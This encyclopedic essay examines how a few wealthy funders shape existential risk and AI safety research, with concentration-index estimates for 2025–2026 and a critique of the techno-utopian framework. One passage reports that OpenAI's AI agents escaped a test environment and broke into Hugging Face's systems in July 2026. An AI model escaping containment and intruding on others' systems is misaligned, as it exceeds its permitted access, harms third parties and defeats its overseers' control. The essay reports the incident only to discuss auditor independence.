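# Funding concentration and epistemic diversity in existential risk research: the critique from inside the field

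## Existential risk research, its funders and the argument in outline

Existential risk research is a small academic field that studies how humanity might die out, or permanently lose the chance of a good future, and how to prevent either. It took shape in the early 2000s. Private donors, several of them technology billionaires, have since given its institutions hundreds of millions of dollars, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become its largest subject. Some of the field's own researchers argue that because the field depends on a few wealthy funders who share one picture of the future, it studies some views of AI risk and neglects others. This criticism is best known from *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, and a forum post in which Cremer described the resistance the paper had met, both from December 2021.

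### The term and the field

Scientists worried about human extinction long before it became a field of study. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and others modelled how soot from burning cities could block the sunlight that crops need. Each warning concerned a single threat. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, dates its beginning as a unified subject to a 2002 paper by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who grouped all such threats into one class and asked what they had in common.

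Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that definition covers outcomes that leave people alive. A civilisation that collapsed and never recovered would count, and on Bostrom's account so would one that stopped short of the technology it might have reached. In this respect the term is wider than "global catastrophic risk", which usually means a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, a tenth in some versions. It is also narrower, because it excludes global catastrophes from which humanity recovers, as it did from the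 Black Death. Defining the term by humanity's "potential" requires a judgement about what humanity ought to become, and much of the later quarrel is over whose judgement the field has been using. Bostrom gave one answer in a second early paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which estimated how many happy lives the future could hold and so how much extinction would destroy.

### Four centres

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), traces its first money to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. A small part of the gift paid a few people for three years. They worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with European Union money, and their director tried to keep them free of teaching and of the usual pressure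 to publish in journals. The institute grew, and its biggest donor came to be Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that lives chiefly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and then let the remaining contracts lapse. Former staff told Ough much the same, though some also faulted Bostrom's management. Donors don't seem to have caused the closure. One offered to pay for an expansion of the institute's COVID-19 forecasting, but the university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept. Oxford ended the institute, which shows that a centre can depend on its host as well as on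 its funders.

The other three centres are younger. Seth Baum, a risk scholar, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. The technology investor Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit outside any university, followed in 2014. It started with a large donation from Elon Musk, who also joined CSER's advisory board.

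Researchers in these places did not all think alike. Beard and Torres describe three "waves" of research, which overlapped and did not replace one another. Bostrom's early work belongs to the first, and the second came with the effective altruism movement. The third, which they find in some of the centres and among scientists arriving from other disciplines, gives less attention to single causes of catastrophe and more to how failures in food, climate and politics might compound. One of their examples is Baum's 2014 paper with the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh, on the thresholds beyond which human society might not recover from environmental damage. Anyone who says that researchers in the field share a single view has to account for this work or show that it has had little influence.

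### How AI came first

In 2002 Bostrom ranked AI only fourth among the ways in which intelligent life might suddenly go extinct. The ranking was roughly by likelihood, and he wrote that it was mainly meant to give others something to discuss. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and third the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. The fourth, "badly programmed superintelligence", was a machine far cleverer than people and with the wrong goals.

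The order changed in the following decade. As AI research picked up again after a slack period, FHI wound down most of its work on human enhancement. Bostrom was writing a book on catastrophic risks in general, and one chapter grew into the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Musk praised it in public and soon gave money to FHI; Ough calls his donation the first major funding for work on AI safety. In *The Precipice* (2020), another book for general readers, the FHI philosopher Toby Ord named AI as the largest source of existential risk over the coming century. By Cremer and Kemp's count from its grants database, Open Philanthropy had by December 2021 put more money into risks from AI than into biosecurity and other global catastrophic risks together, though not every AI grant concerned existential risk.

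FHI's interest in AI came before the large sums for AI, so donors did not introduce the idea there. They may still have decided how far it spread and how many people worked on it rather than on something else, but the history of one institute can't settle whether they did.

### Effective altruism and the private grant

Much of the money and many of the recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Ord, one of its founders, also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. The movement first focused on global poverty. Some members then reasoned that if everybody's welfare counts equally, and if most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born, the best thing to do is to protect the long-run future. This argument is the core of longtermism, and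 it leads quickly to a concern with existential risk.

Beard and Torres credit the movement with helping to found CSER and the Future of Life Institute and with supporting FHI. They think committed longtermists from the movement make up a large part of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority". This is an informed guess rather than a count. Both knew the field from inside, Beard from working at CSER and Torres as a longtermist who later became a critic of the idea.

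A public research council usually invites applications, sends them to outside referees and has a panel rank them. A private funder may do the same but doesn't have to. At a large foundation, a programme officer typically picks an area, looks for promising people or hears from them, examines a proposal and recommends a sum. A senior colleague or the donor then approves it. A single rich donor can decide after a conversation. Bostrom learned from a fellow philosopher that Martin meant to pay for research on the future, and made his case to Oxford's development office. According to institute lore, the two men also sat side by side at a dinner, but Ough found that the details had grown hazy after twenty years.

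Funders' terms vary as much as their procedures. The reinsurance company Amlin paid part of FHI's costs in the early days, and in return the institute had to do research related to insurance. Later funding came with fewer obligations.

Funders close to effective altruism also applied a test that Beard and Torres trace to Open Philanthropy. It holds that a cause deserves money if the problem is important, work on it can make a difference and others neglect it. AI did well on this test. Governments and universities already had people working on nuclear weapons and climate change, but few people worked on how to make a superintelligent machine share human values, so an additional researcher on that problem could be expected to achieve more. Beard and Torres point out that someone could accept this reasoning without thinking AI the most likely cause of catastrophe. Grantmakers who gave a large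 share of their grants to AI therefore did not necessarily think it the greatest danger.

Such funding is useful because it moves fast and can support a subject with no settled methods and no department to house it, as was largely true of existential risk in 2005. The drawback is that a few people decide much of what gets funded, and a researcher they turn down may have nowhere else to apply. How serious this is depends on how many funders there are and how much they differ.

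### The paper and the post

In 2021 Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at CSER, both centres with ties to the donors they wrote about. They posted their paper as a preprint on SSRN on 28 December 2021, and it appeared on arXiv in January 2022. In September 2024 it became the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and Tom Hobson, after the history by Beard and Torres. In a summary added to that version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue more sharply than before that the field's dominant approach matches the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

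Cremer and Kemp's paper is mainly about method, ethics and democracy, though people often remember it as an attack on funders. They argue that the field's most influential framework, which they call the techno-utopian approach, rests on moral views that few people hold, defines its central term too vaguely and ignores other disciplines' knowledge of how to assess risk, and that its recommendations could themselves do harm. They discuss funding only briefly. A footnote gives an admittedly incomplete list of large donors, and they write that the framework "appears to resonate with key funders", citing one funder's essays as an example. In a passage on elitism, they add that the field's wealthy supporters often hold advisory positions too. The closing recommendations, none of which concerns funding, are that researchers should separate the study of risks from the ethics of extinction, state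 their assumptions, learn from fields such as climate science, include more kinds of thinkers and put policy proposals before citizens.

Cremer claimed in a forum post, rather than in the paper, that fear of funders keeps critics quiet. Beard and Torres say more cautiously that some critics may have censored themselves for fear of driving resources away. Cremer's post also called for breaking up the big funding bodies. It reports private conversations, whereas the paper offers arguments and citations that anyone can check, so a good reply to one may not answer the other.

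Others besides Cremer and Kemp asked how varied the field was. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), which CSER put on its website in June 2023, treated diversity, pluralism and accountability as open and urgent questions, but its summary did not mention funders.

### The argument in five premises

Neither text lays the funding argument out step by step. Put together, they yield this:

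1. A few funders supply most of the field's money.
2. These funders share one framework, that is, one set of views about what the future should hold and which dangers matter most.
3. Researchers and centres depend on these funders enough for the funders' views to shape research.
4. The range of views on AI risk that the field studies is therefore narrower than it would otherwise be.
5. This narrowness makes the field's conclusions less reliable or less legitimate.

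In the paper, Cremer and Kemp give some support to the first two premises and argue at length for something close to the fifth. The third premise rests largely on the post. On the fourth, they complain in the paper that the field ranks AI above dangers for which there is better evidence and prefers research on safe AI to delaying or stopping development, but they don't try to show that funding is the reason.

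Each premise can be true or false independently of the others. If a field had three donors who disagreed about nearly everything, the first premise would hold and the second would fail. The third would fail if donors who agreed still paid for whatever good researchers wanted to do, or if the researchers had other income. The fourth is harder to test than it looks because it makes a causal claim. Even if nearly everyone in the field held the same view of AI, they might have come to it by argument, or the subject might have attracted people who already held it. In either case, a dozen new funders would change little. Supporting the premise requires comparing the field with what it would have been under other funders, which nobody can observe.

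The last premise contains two complaints. The first is that people who share assumptions will miss the same mistakes. The second is that a small group should not decide for everyone which risks to run, even if it judges those risks correctly. Cremer and Kemp make both complaints, and they grant that the number of people who share a moral view is no evidence of whether it is right. Evidence that the field's conclusions were accurate would therefore answer the first complaint but not the second.

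## How concentrated the funding is

Nobody publishes complete accounts for existential risk research, so the claim that a few funders supply most of its money rests on estimates. People who accept the same estimates can still disagree about how concentrated the funding is, because they measure different things.

### Share, index and dependence

The largest funder's share is the easiest measure to understand, but it doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. A funder that gives half the money has a serious rival if a single donor gives the other half, but not if that half is spread across fifty donors.

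The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study monopolies, takes every funder into account. It is the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, with each share written as a fraction. One divided by the index is the "effective number" of funders, the number of equally large funders that would give the same index. Four equal funders, for example, have an index of 0.25 and an effective number of four.

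In a hypothetical field where one funder gives 80% of the money and four others give 5% each, the index is 0.64 plus four times 0.0025, or 0.65, and the effective number of funders is about 1.5. If the largest funder splits into two halves of 40% each, the index drops to 0.33 and the effective number doubles to about 3. That gain is real only if the two halves judge proposals independently. If they hire the same kind of people and trust the same referees, they will accept and reject the same proposals, and a researcher rejected by one half will gain nothing by applying to the other.

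A single organisation's position is described by its funder dependence, the share of its income that one funder could withdraw, which neither number measures. If a field has two equally large funders, the index is 0.5 however they divide their grants. The loss of one funder closes half the field's centres if each funder is the sole supporter of half of them, but if both contribute equally to every centre, it halves every budget and perhaps closes none.

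### The figures up to 2025

Cremer and Kemp calculated that by 1 December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI (not all of them existential), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. AI received about 59% of this $332 million. One grant of $55 million paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. FHI had received a total of a little over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp also listed other donors, including Musk, who had started the Future of Life Institute with $10 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had backed the institute's $25 million programme on AI safety.

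These figures show where much of the money came from, but they aren't enough to compute a concentration index, because Cremer and Kemp don't give the total needed to work out each funder's share. They also list one funder's grants over several years alongside single gifts from other people.

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, excluding government and industry money, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy. Todd had just helped recommend grants for another funder. He found that Good Ventures often supplied 80% of the income of the organisations it supported, which he called an extreme degree of centralisation.

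Good Ventures had also stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on the possible sentience of digital minds. Todd guessed that organisations in the excluded categories had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic capital, and that they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the grant round he had worked on. Some organisations in the field therefore relied heavily on a donor that others could not approach at all. Good Ventures has since become willing to consider more proposals on right-of-centre AI policy, case by case.

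In advice to other donors written under its old name, Coefficient Giving conceded that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. Under such a limit, outside donations allow a grantee to accept more from Good Ventures. An organisation that takes at most half its income from Good Ventures can accept one more dollar from it for every dollar raised elsewhere, and one that takes at most a third can accept fifty cents. Coefficient has sometimes formally offered to match outside gifts to encourage grantees to find more donors. The limit protects a grantee's independence, but it also means that an organisation with no other donors can't grow, however much Good Ventures likes its work.

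### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly had another very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Early that year his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund quickly gave away $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an online compilation rather than a primary record. The fund collapsed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

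Some organisations had planned around promised grants that never came, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Recipients also faced clawbacks, in which the administrators of a bankrupt company demand the return of money it has already paid out. People who had left jobs to start projects now had to compete with more people than before for roughly the amount of money that had been available before the fund. Years later, one person who works on AI safety guessed that the fund had doubled the money available for the subject. The same person guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career choices they came to regret, though nobody has counted them.

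The Future Fund made the field less concentrated as measured by the index, because its arrival reduced Open Philanthropy's share of funding. But organisations funded only by the Future Fund were still exposed when it collapsed. The collapse is an imperfect test of concentration because it was caused by fraud, and grantees do not usually face demands for repayment when a donor loses a fortune honestly. Still, a new funder protects an organisation only if the organisation has at least one other funder or can find one quickly.

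Later changes in the total are less clear. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum tally by a user named Jacco, found that grants connected with effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022, though a later note says that additional data changed some of its conclusions. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem*, found that giving grew to about $1.2 billion in 2024. They credited two newer sources, Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund, with making the movement's giving less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Both tallies include global health and other causes, so a change in either may not reflect a change in funding for existential risk research.

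### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

The most detailed public estimates of who funds AI safety date from the summer of 2026. Many are best guesses from public information. For funders that support several causes, the estimates are meant to include only AI safety funding. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
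| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 226 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | not known | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | not known | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 89 | 30 | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors choose grants together | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
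| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 27 | 20 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool of several donors | 10 | not known | 10 | 1 |
| Manifund, a platform for fast public grants | 6 | 234 | 6 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants | 3 | not known | 3 | 1 |

For the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund there is only one yearly figure, which stands in both columns.

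In 2025 the listed funders gave $554 million, 72% of it from Coefficient. The index was 0.54, equivalent to about 1.8 effective funders, which is close to the invented field above. In 2026 the total is expected to be nearly $1.8 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to 56%, the index falling to 0.37, and the effective number of funders rising to about 2.7. The three largest funders still supply 89% of the money in both years. Most of the change is within the top three, where Longview and the OpenAI Foundation have grown into substantial alternatives to Coefficient.

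Coefficient's $400 million for 2025 counts only public grants from two of its funds. A commenter on Jacco's tally thought the public database might be missing as much as half of the year's spending on catastrophic risks. If so, and if those grants were still missing when the later estimates were made, the true figure could be near $800 million, which would raise the index to 0.71 and Coefficient's share to 84%.

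The $1 billion expected for 2026 looks too high. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects it to give about $2 billion in total that year, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). Roughly half of that goes to charities recommended by GiveWell, which works on global health. The remaining $1 billion also funds animal welfare and Coefficient's other causes, so AI safety can't receive all of it. If AI safety got $600 million, the index would be 0.29 and the effective number about 3.5.

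Several smaller entries are also uncertain. The estimate for Longview is double the growth in its reported grants during the first half of 2026, when they rose from $89 million to $266 million. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million for AI safety is a guess. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million covers all its grants. A separate tally of the 89 organisations it supported in 2025 assigns about $29 million to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Other catastrophic risks received between $30,000 and $292,000. Researchers who study volcanoes or nuclear winter have access to much less funding than the table suggests.

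Some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient gives to BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons got its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, but its donors can choose whose evaluations to follow and can bring their own evaluators (Zvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Tallinn's contribution belongs with the rest of Tallinn's giving if the aim is to show who could cut off the money, but the platform may need its own row if the aim is to show whose judgement a proposal has to satisfy. The sums are too small to change the index much. Without Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot, the figure for 2026 is 0.38.

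A larger problem is that the table omits some donors, including the Future of Life Institute, to which Buterin gave $665 million, and old American foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur, which have begun to support work on AI safety and governance. Adding them would lower the index, but these figures are not enough to calculate by how much.

The evaluation of proposals may be more concentrated than the money. An estimate from inside Coefficient is that between 30 and 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025, three investigators handled Coefficient's technical AI safety grants, which totaled more than $140 million that year, up from $40 million in 2024. If a new billionaire donor hires from this small group, the field gains money but may not gain a different view of what to fund.

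### Governments and the companies' own research

The table leaves out two large sources of funding. Governments have started to pay for AI safety research, often through their own institutes. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ safety researchers, but no public accounts separate this spending from their other research costs.

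An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2025 governments spent $150 million on AI safety research and three companies spent $100 million each. Adding these sums to the table cuts Coefficient's share from 72% to 40% and the index from 0.54 to 0.22, and raises the effective number of funders from about 1.8 to 4.6. Someone who wanted the funding to look diverse could therefore choose to count this way. But five sources would supply 85% of the money, so it would still be true that a few funders dominate, but no longer that a single funder does.

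Which count is right depends on the researcher. An engineer who can choose between a company, a government institute and a non-profit has several possible funders. A philosopher at a university who wants to argue against building superintelligent machines can't apply for a company's internal budget, and her work may not fit a government institute's programme either. The philanthropic figures describe her options more accurately, and Cremer and Kemp wrote mostly about people in her position.

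Public money does not guarantee variety, and in China the absence of a dominant donor has left AI safety researchers with fewer options. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) reports that independent AI safety organisations there have almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. Charities must register and accept government supervision, and a 2016 law places charity work under Communist Party leadership, which leaves the state to take the lead. ChinaTalk observes that one or two interested billionaires could finance a sizeable field, but none has done so, and a graduate who worries about AI is still expected to find another job eventually.

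### Fortunes that rise and fall together

The effective number of funders is a poor guide to a field's security if the same event could ruin them all. A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that every funder's giving fluctuates by the same proportion, and that the fluctuations of any two funders have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If H is the concentration index, the variance of the field's total income is proportional to

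H + ρ(1 − H).

One divided by this quantity gives the effective number of funders, adjusted for correlation. It equals the ordinary effective number when ρ is 0 and equals one when ρ is 1, however many funders there are. The index expected for 2026 is 0.37, which gives 2.7 effective funders if they are independent and about 1.5 if their correlation is 0.5. If the 2025 funders were independent, a correlation of 0.27 in 2026 would cancel the whole improvement since 2025.

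Such a correlation is likely because much of the new money comes from shares in AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public in the autumn of 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion. After the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report, put them at $112 billion. The pledges tripled in value within months because the share price rose, and they could lose value as quickly. They are not legally binding, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

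The company itself plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together held about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth each year would release $37 billion. Most of it may go to global health, animal welfare or causes nobody has thought of yet, but 1% of that $37 billion would equal two-thirds of the total in the 2025 column above.

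Older funders are exposed too, though it is hard to say how much. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025, compared with a personal fortune of $11 billion and roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures. The stake was a small part of the total, although the company has grown since. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that a good deal of both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

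Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might be fine, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in a world where AI had slowed down. The Next Web argues nearly the opposite, that budgets for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing grew stronger. Which argument holds depends on why the AI companies lose their value. If their systems stop improving, the work becomes less urgent. But if the cause is a serious accident, or a government shutting one of the companies down, researchers could lose their income when people most need their advice.

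### Money from the companies under review

A correlated fortune can also give the donor an interest in what the research finds. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient had granted about $36.6 million the previous November. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

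The Next Web treats this case as a sign that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. The grant is weak evidence for that, because Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. According to Forbes India, neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. The worry applies better to the money on its way from Anthropic employees. If they fund organisations that examine Anthropic, their donations and the value of their remaining shares will both depend on the company's success.

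Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends reviews by outside bodies with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do those reviews. Transformer, which reported this, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

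Such money can steer the field without anyone giving an order. Donors who work at an AI company may believe that technical research inside and around the companies is the best way to make AI safe, and give accordingly. Groups that want to halt AI development would then receive little. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants such a halt, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is poor evidence of motive, since a funder may reject a proposal because it thinks the plan is bad. One proposed test is whether organisations that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field over five years. This could reveal a pattern, but it would not explain how money alters research choices.

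Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and Tuna said the aim was to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The move prevents them from profiting personally, but the money available for grants is still linked to the company's success, because any large return will go back into philanthropy. Berger told an interviewer that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He defended philanthropic funding for oversight, arguing that governments move slowly and the companies should not regulate themselves. This is a good argument for funding oversight from outside the companies, but it is less reassuring if the outside money consists of their shares.

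### Few donors or few causes for concern?

Defenders of the big funders say the funding is concentrated because for a long time hardly anyone else wanted to pay. The first large donor to a neglected subject will dominate it until others arrive. The early history of the field supports this explanation, and so does the example of China, where no such donor has appeared.

The reply also exposes a flaw in using the index as a measure of health. If Coefficient had given only $200 million in 2025, half the amount in the table, the index would have fallen from 0.54 to 0.37. The index falls by the same amount in the 2026 estimates, but there the cause is more than a billion dollars in added funding. People who worry about concentration should not welcome a fall caused by a funding cut.

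The explanation is a strong defence against blame, but it does not refute the premise that funding is concentrated. A researcher with only one possible funder still depends on that funder, whether others were driven away or never came. The explanation is also weaker in 2026 than it was in 2015, because other donors now exist and the question is now where their money should go. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

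That same month an adviser to large donors argued that the new money should go towards building rivals to Coefficient, and that two organisations of its present size would be better than one twice as large. The adviser compared the field to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and proposed testing for over-concentration by asking whether another funder could take over most of a grantee's budget if the main one left. For many of Coefficient's grantees, no other funder could. One programme officer's error can then close an organisation, and a scandal at one foundation can damage the whole field. A giant funder is also badly suited to small grants, because judging a $100,000 experiment takes different methods and a different speed from judging a $100 million programme.

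The adviser admits that this conclusion favours his own business, since he runs a fund and sells advice to donors. He also lists serious objections to it. New foundations might poach staff from the existing ones, make worse grants while they learn, or pay twice for the same work. If they hire from the same circle, they could reproduce the same views.

His most serious objection is that having more funders makes it more likely that somebody will support a harmful project. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one. If they judge independently, the project gets money almost 10% of the time with two funders and 54% of the time with fifteen. More funders also help good projects that are hard to recognise. If each funder wrongly refuses such a project 30% of the time, two independent funders will both refuse it only 9% of the time. Whether a field would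 benefit from more funders depends partly on which error would do more harm, and in AI safety some projects could do real damage.

The adviser expects fewer than fifteen large newcomers and thinks they can contain the danger by consulting one another. But funders who defer to one another's doubts no longer decide independently. They would reject more harmful projects, but also more of the good, unusual ones that a second funder was supposed to support. If they can agree on which projects might cause harm, they could keep part of both benefits by consulting one another only about those and deciding on the rest alone.

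## What the critics call the techno-utopian approach

The second premise of the funding argument is that the field's main funders share one framework. Cremer and Kemp think this framework is the techno-utopian approach, and that the field began with it. The approach combines three philosophical positions that people can also hold separately.

### The three positions

Transhumanists see value in going beyond the present human condition. They hope technology will lengthen life, expand the mind and increase the capacity for happiness. The beings who benefit might be modified humans, machines or people simulated on a computer.

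Under total utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being. Adding a happy person increases that sum, just as improving an existing person's life does, regardless of where or when the person lives.

Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some of our most important choices, the best option is the one with the best expected effect on the far future. To find an expected effect, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

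From these positions Cremer and Kemp assemble three beliefs, which make up the approach:

1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, particularly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling than ours.
2. Failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe.
3. Humanity has an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, if necessary by exceptional actions.

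The sense of duty comes largely from estimates of how many people the future could hold. A low estimate, which assumes humanity never leaves Earth, is 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Bostrom calculated that computers built from the matter in our supercluster of galaxies could run about 10³⁸ simulated people per century. If a future life counts as much as a present one, then even on the low estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as saving ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive.

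A person can accept part of the techno-utopian approach and reject the rest. Someone may want to live for a thousand years without thinking that anyone ought to create more people, and a utilitarian may doubt that we can foresee our effects on the far future at all. Cremer and Kemp are longtermists themselves, though "probs just not the techno utopian kind", as Cremer wrote on the forum. They object to the combination of beliefs, and especially to the second, which makes one vision of the future part of the definition of a catastrophe.

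### Three definitions

In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The development he considered desirable would bring humanity to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible productivity and control over nature. Humanity could fail in four ways: it might die out first; it might never reach maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing; it might reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed condition; or it might arrive safely and come to ruin afterwards.

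Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice*, where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He deliberately leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first bring the risks down to a low level and then take its time to work out what kind of future it wants, a stage he calls the Long Reflection.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives a third definition, covering any event "which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The definition is meant to handle the case of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so it is hard to call the takeover an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Yet people who worry about existential risk want to prevent exactly this sort of event. On the new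 definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, because it removes most of the future's expected value. A later escape is a second event of the opposite kind, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves later gave this idea an exact form. An event C is an existential catastrophe, according to Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, if

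E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)].

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction such as 50% or 90%. By "given", she means to count what C would cause but not what it would merely reveal. In other words, the event must destroy a large part of the expected value that extinction would destroy.

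She also argues that definitions based on potential, once spelled out, amount to definitions based on expected value. Suppose potential means the value of the best future that is still possible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would then destroy no potential, because the best future remains possible. To count the dictatorship as a loss, the definition has to reflect how likely the good futures are, as expected value does.

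### A billion years without progress

Cremer and Kemp apply these definitions to a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Bostrom's typology puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next week. Both are existential catastrophes, because in both humanity stops advancing before it reaches technological maturity.

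Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not think these two outcomes morally equivalent. The typology doesn't imply that they are, since two outcomes can both be bad enough for a category and still differ in how bad they are. But anyone who only counts happy lives will find hardly any difference. Eight billion people at a time, each living 80 years, add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, which is a tiny number compared with 10³⁸ lives in a single century.

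On the expected-value definition, the answer depends on how many future lives one expects, even if the people in the peaceful society live the same way in either case. Suppose there is one chance in a million that humanity will run those 10³⁸ simulated lives, and only for one century. The expected number of lives is then 10³², and a society that settles for 10¹⁷ has lost almost all of them. Now suppose someone is sure that humanity will never leave Earth and expects only 10¹⁶ lives. The same society then has ten times as many lives as expected, so whatever event secured it was a eucatastrophe.

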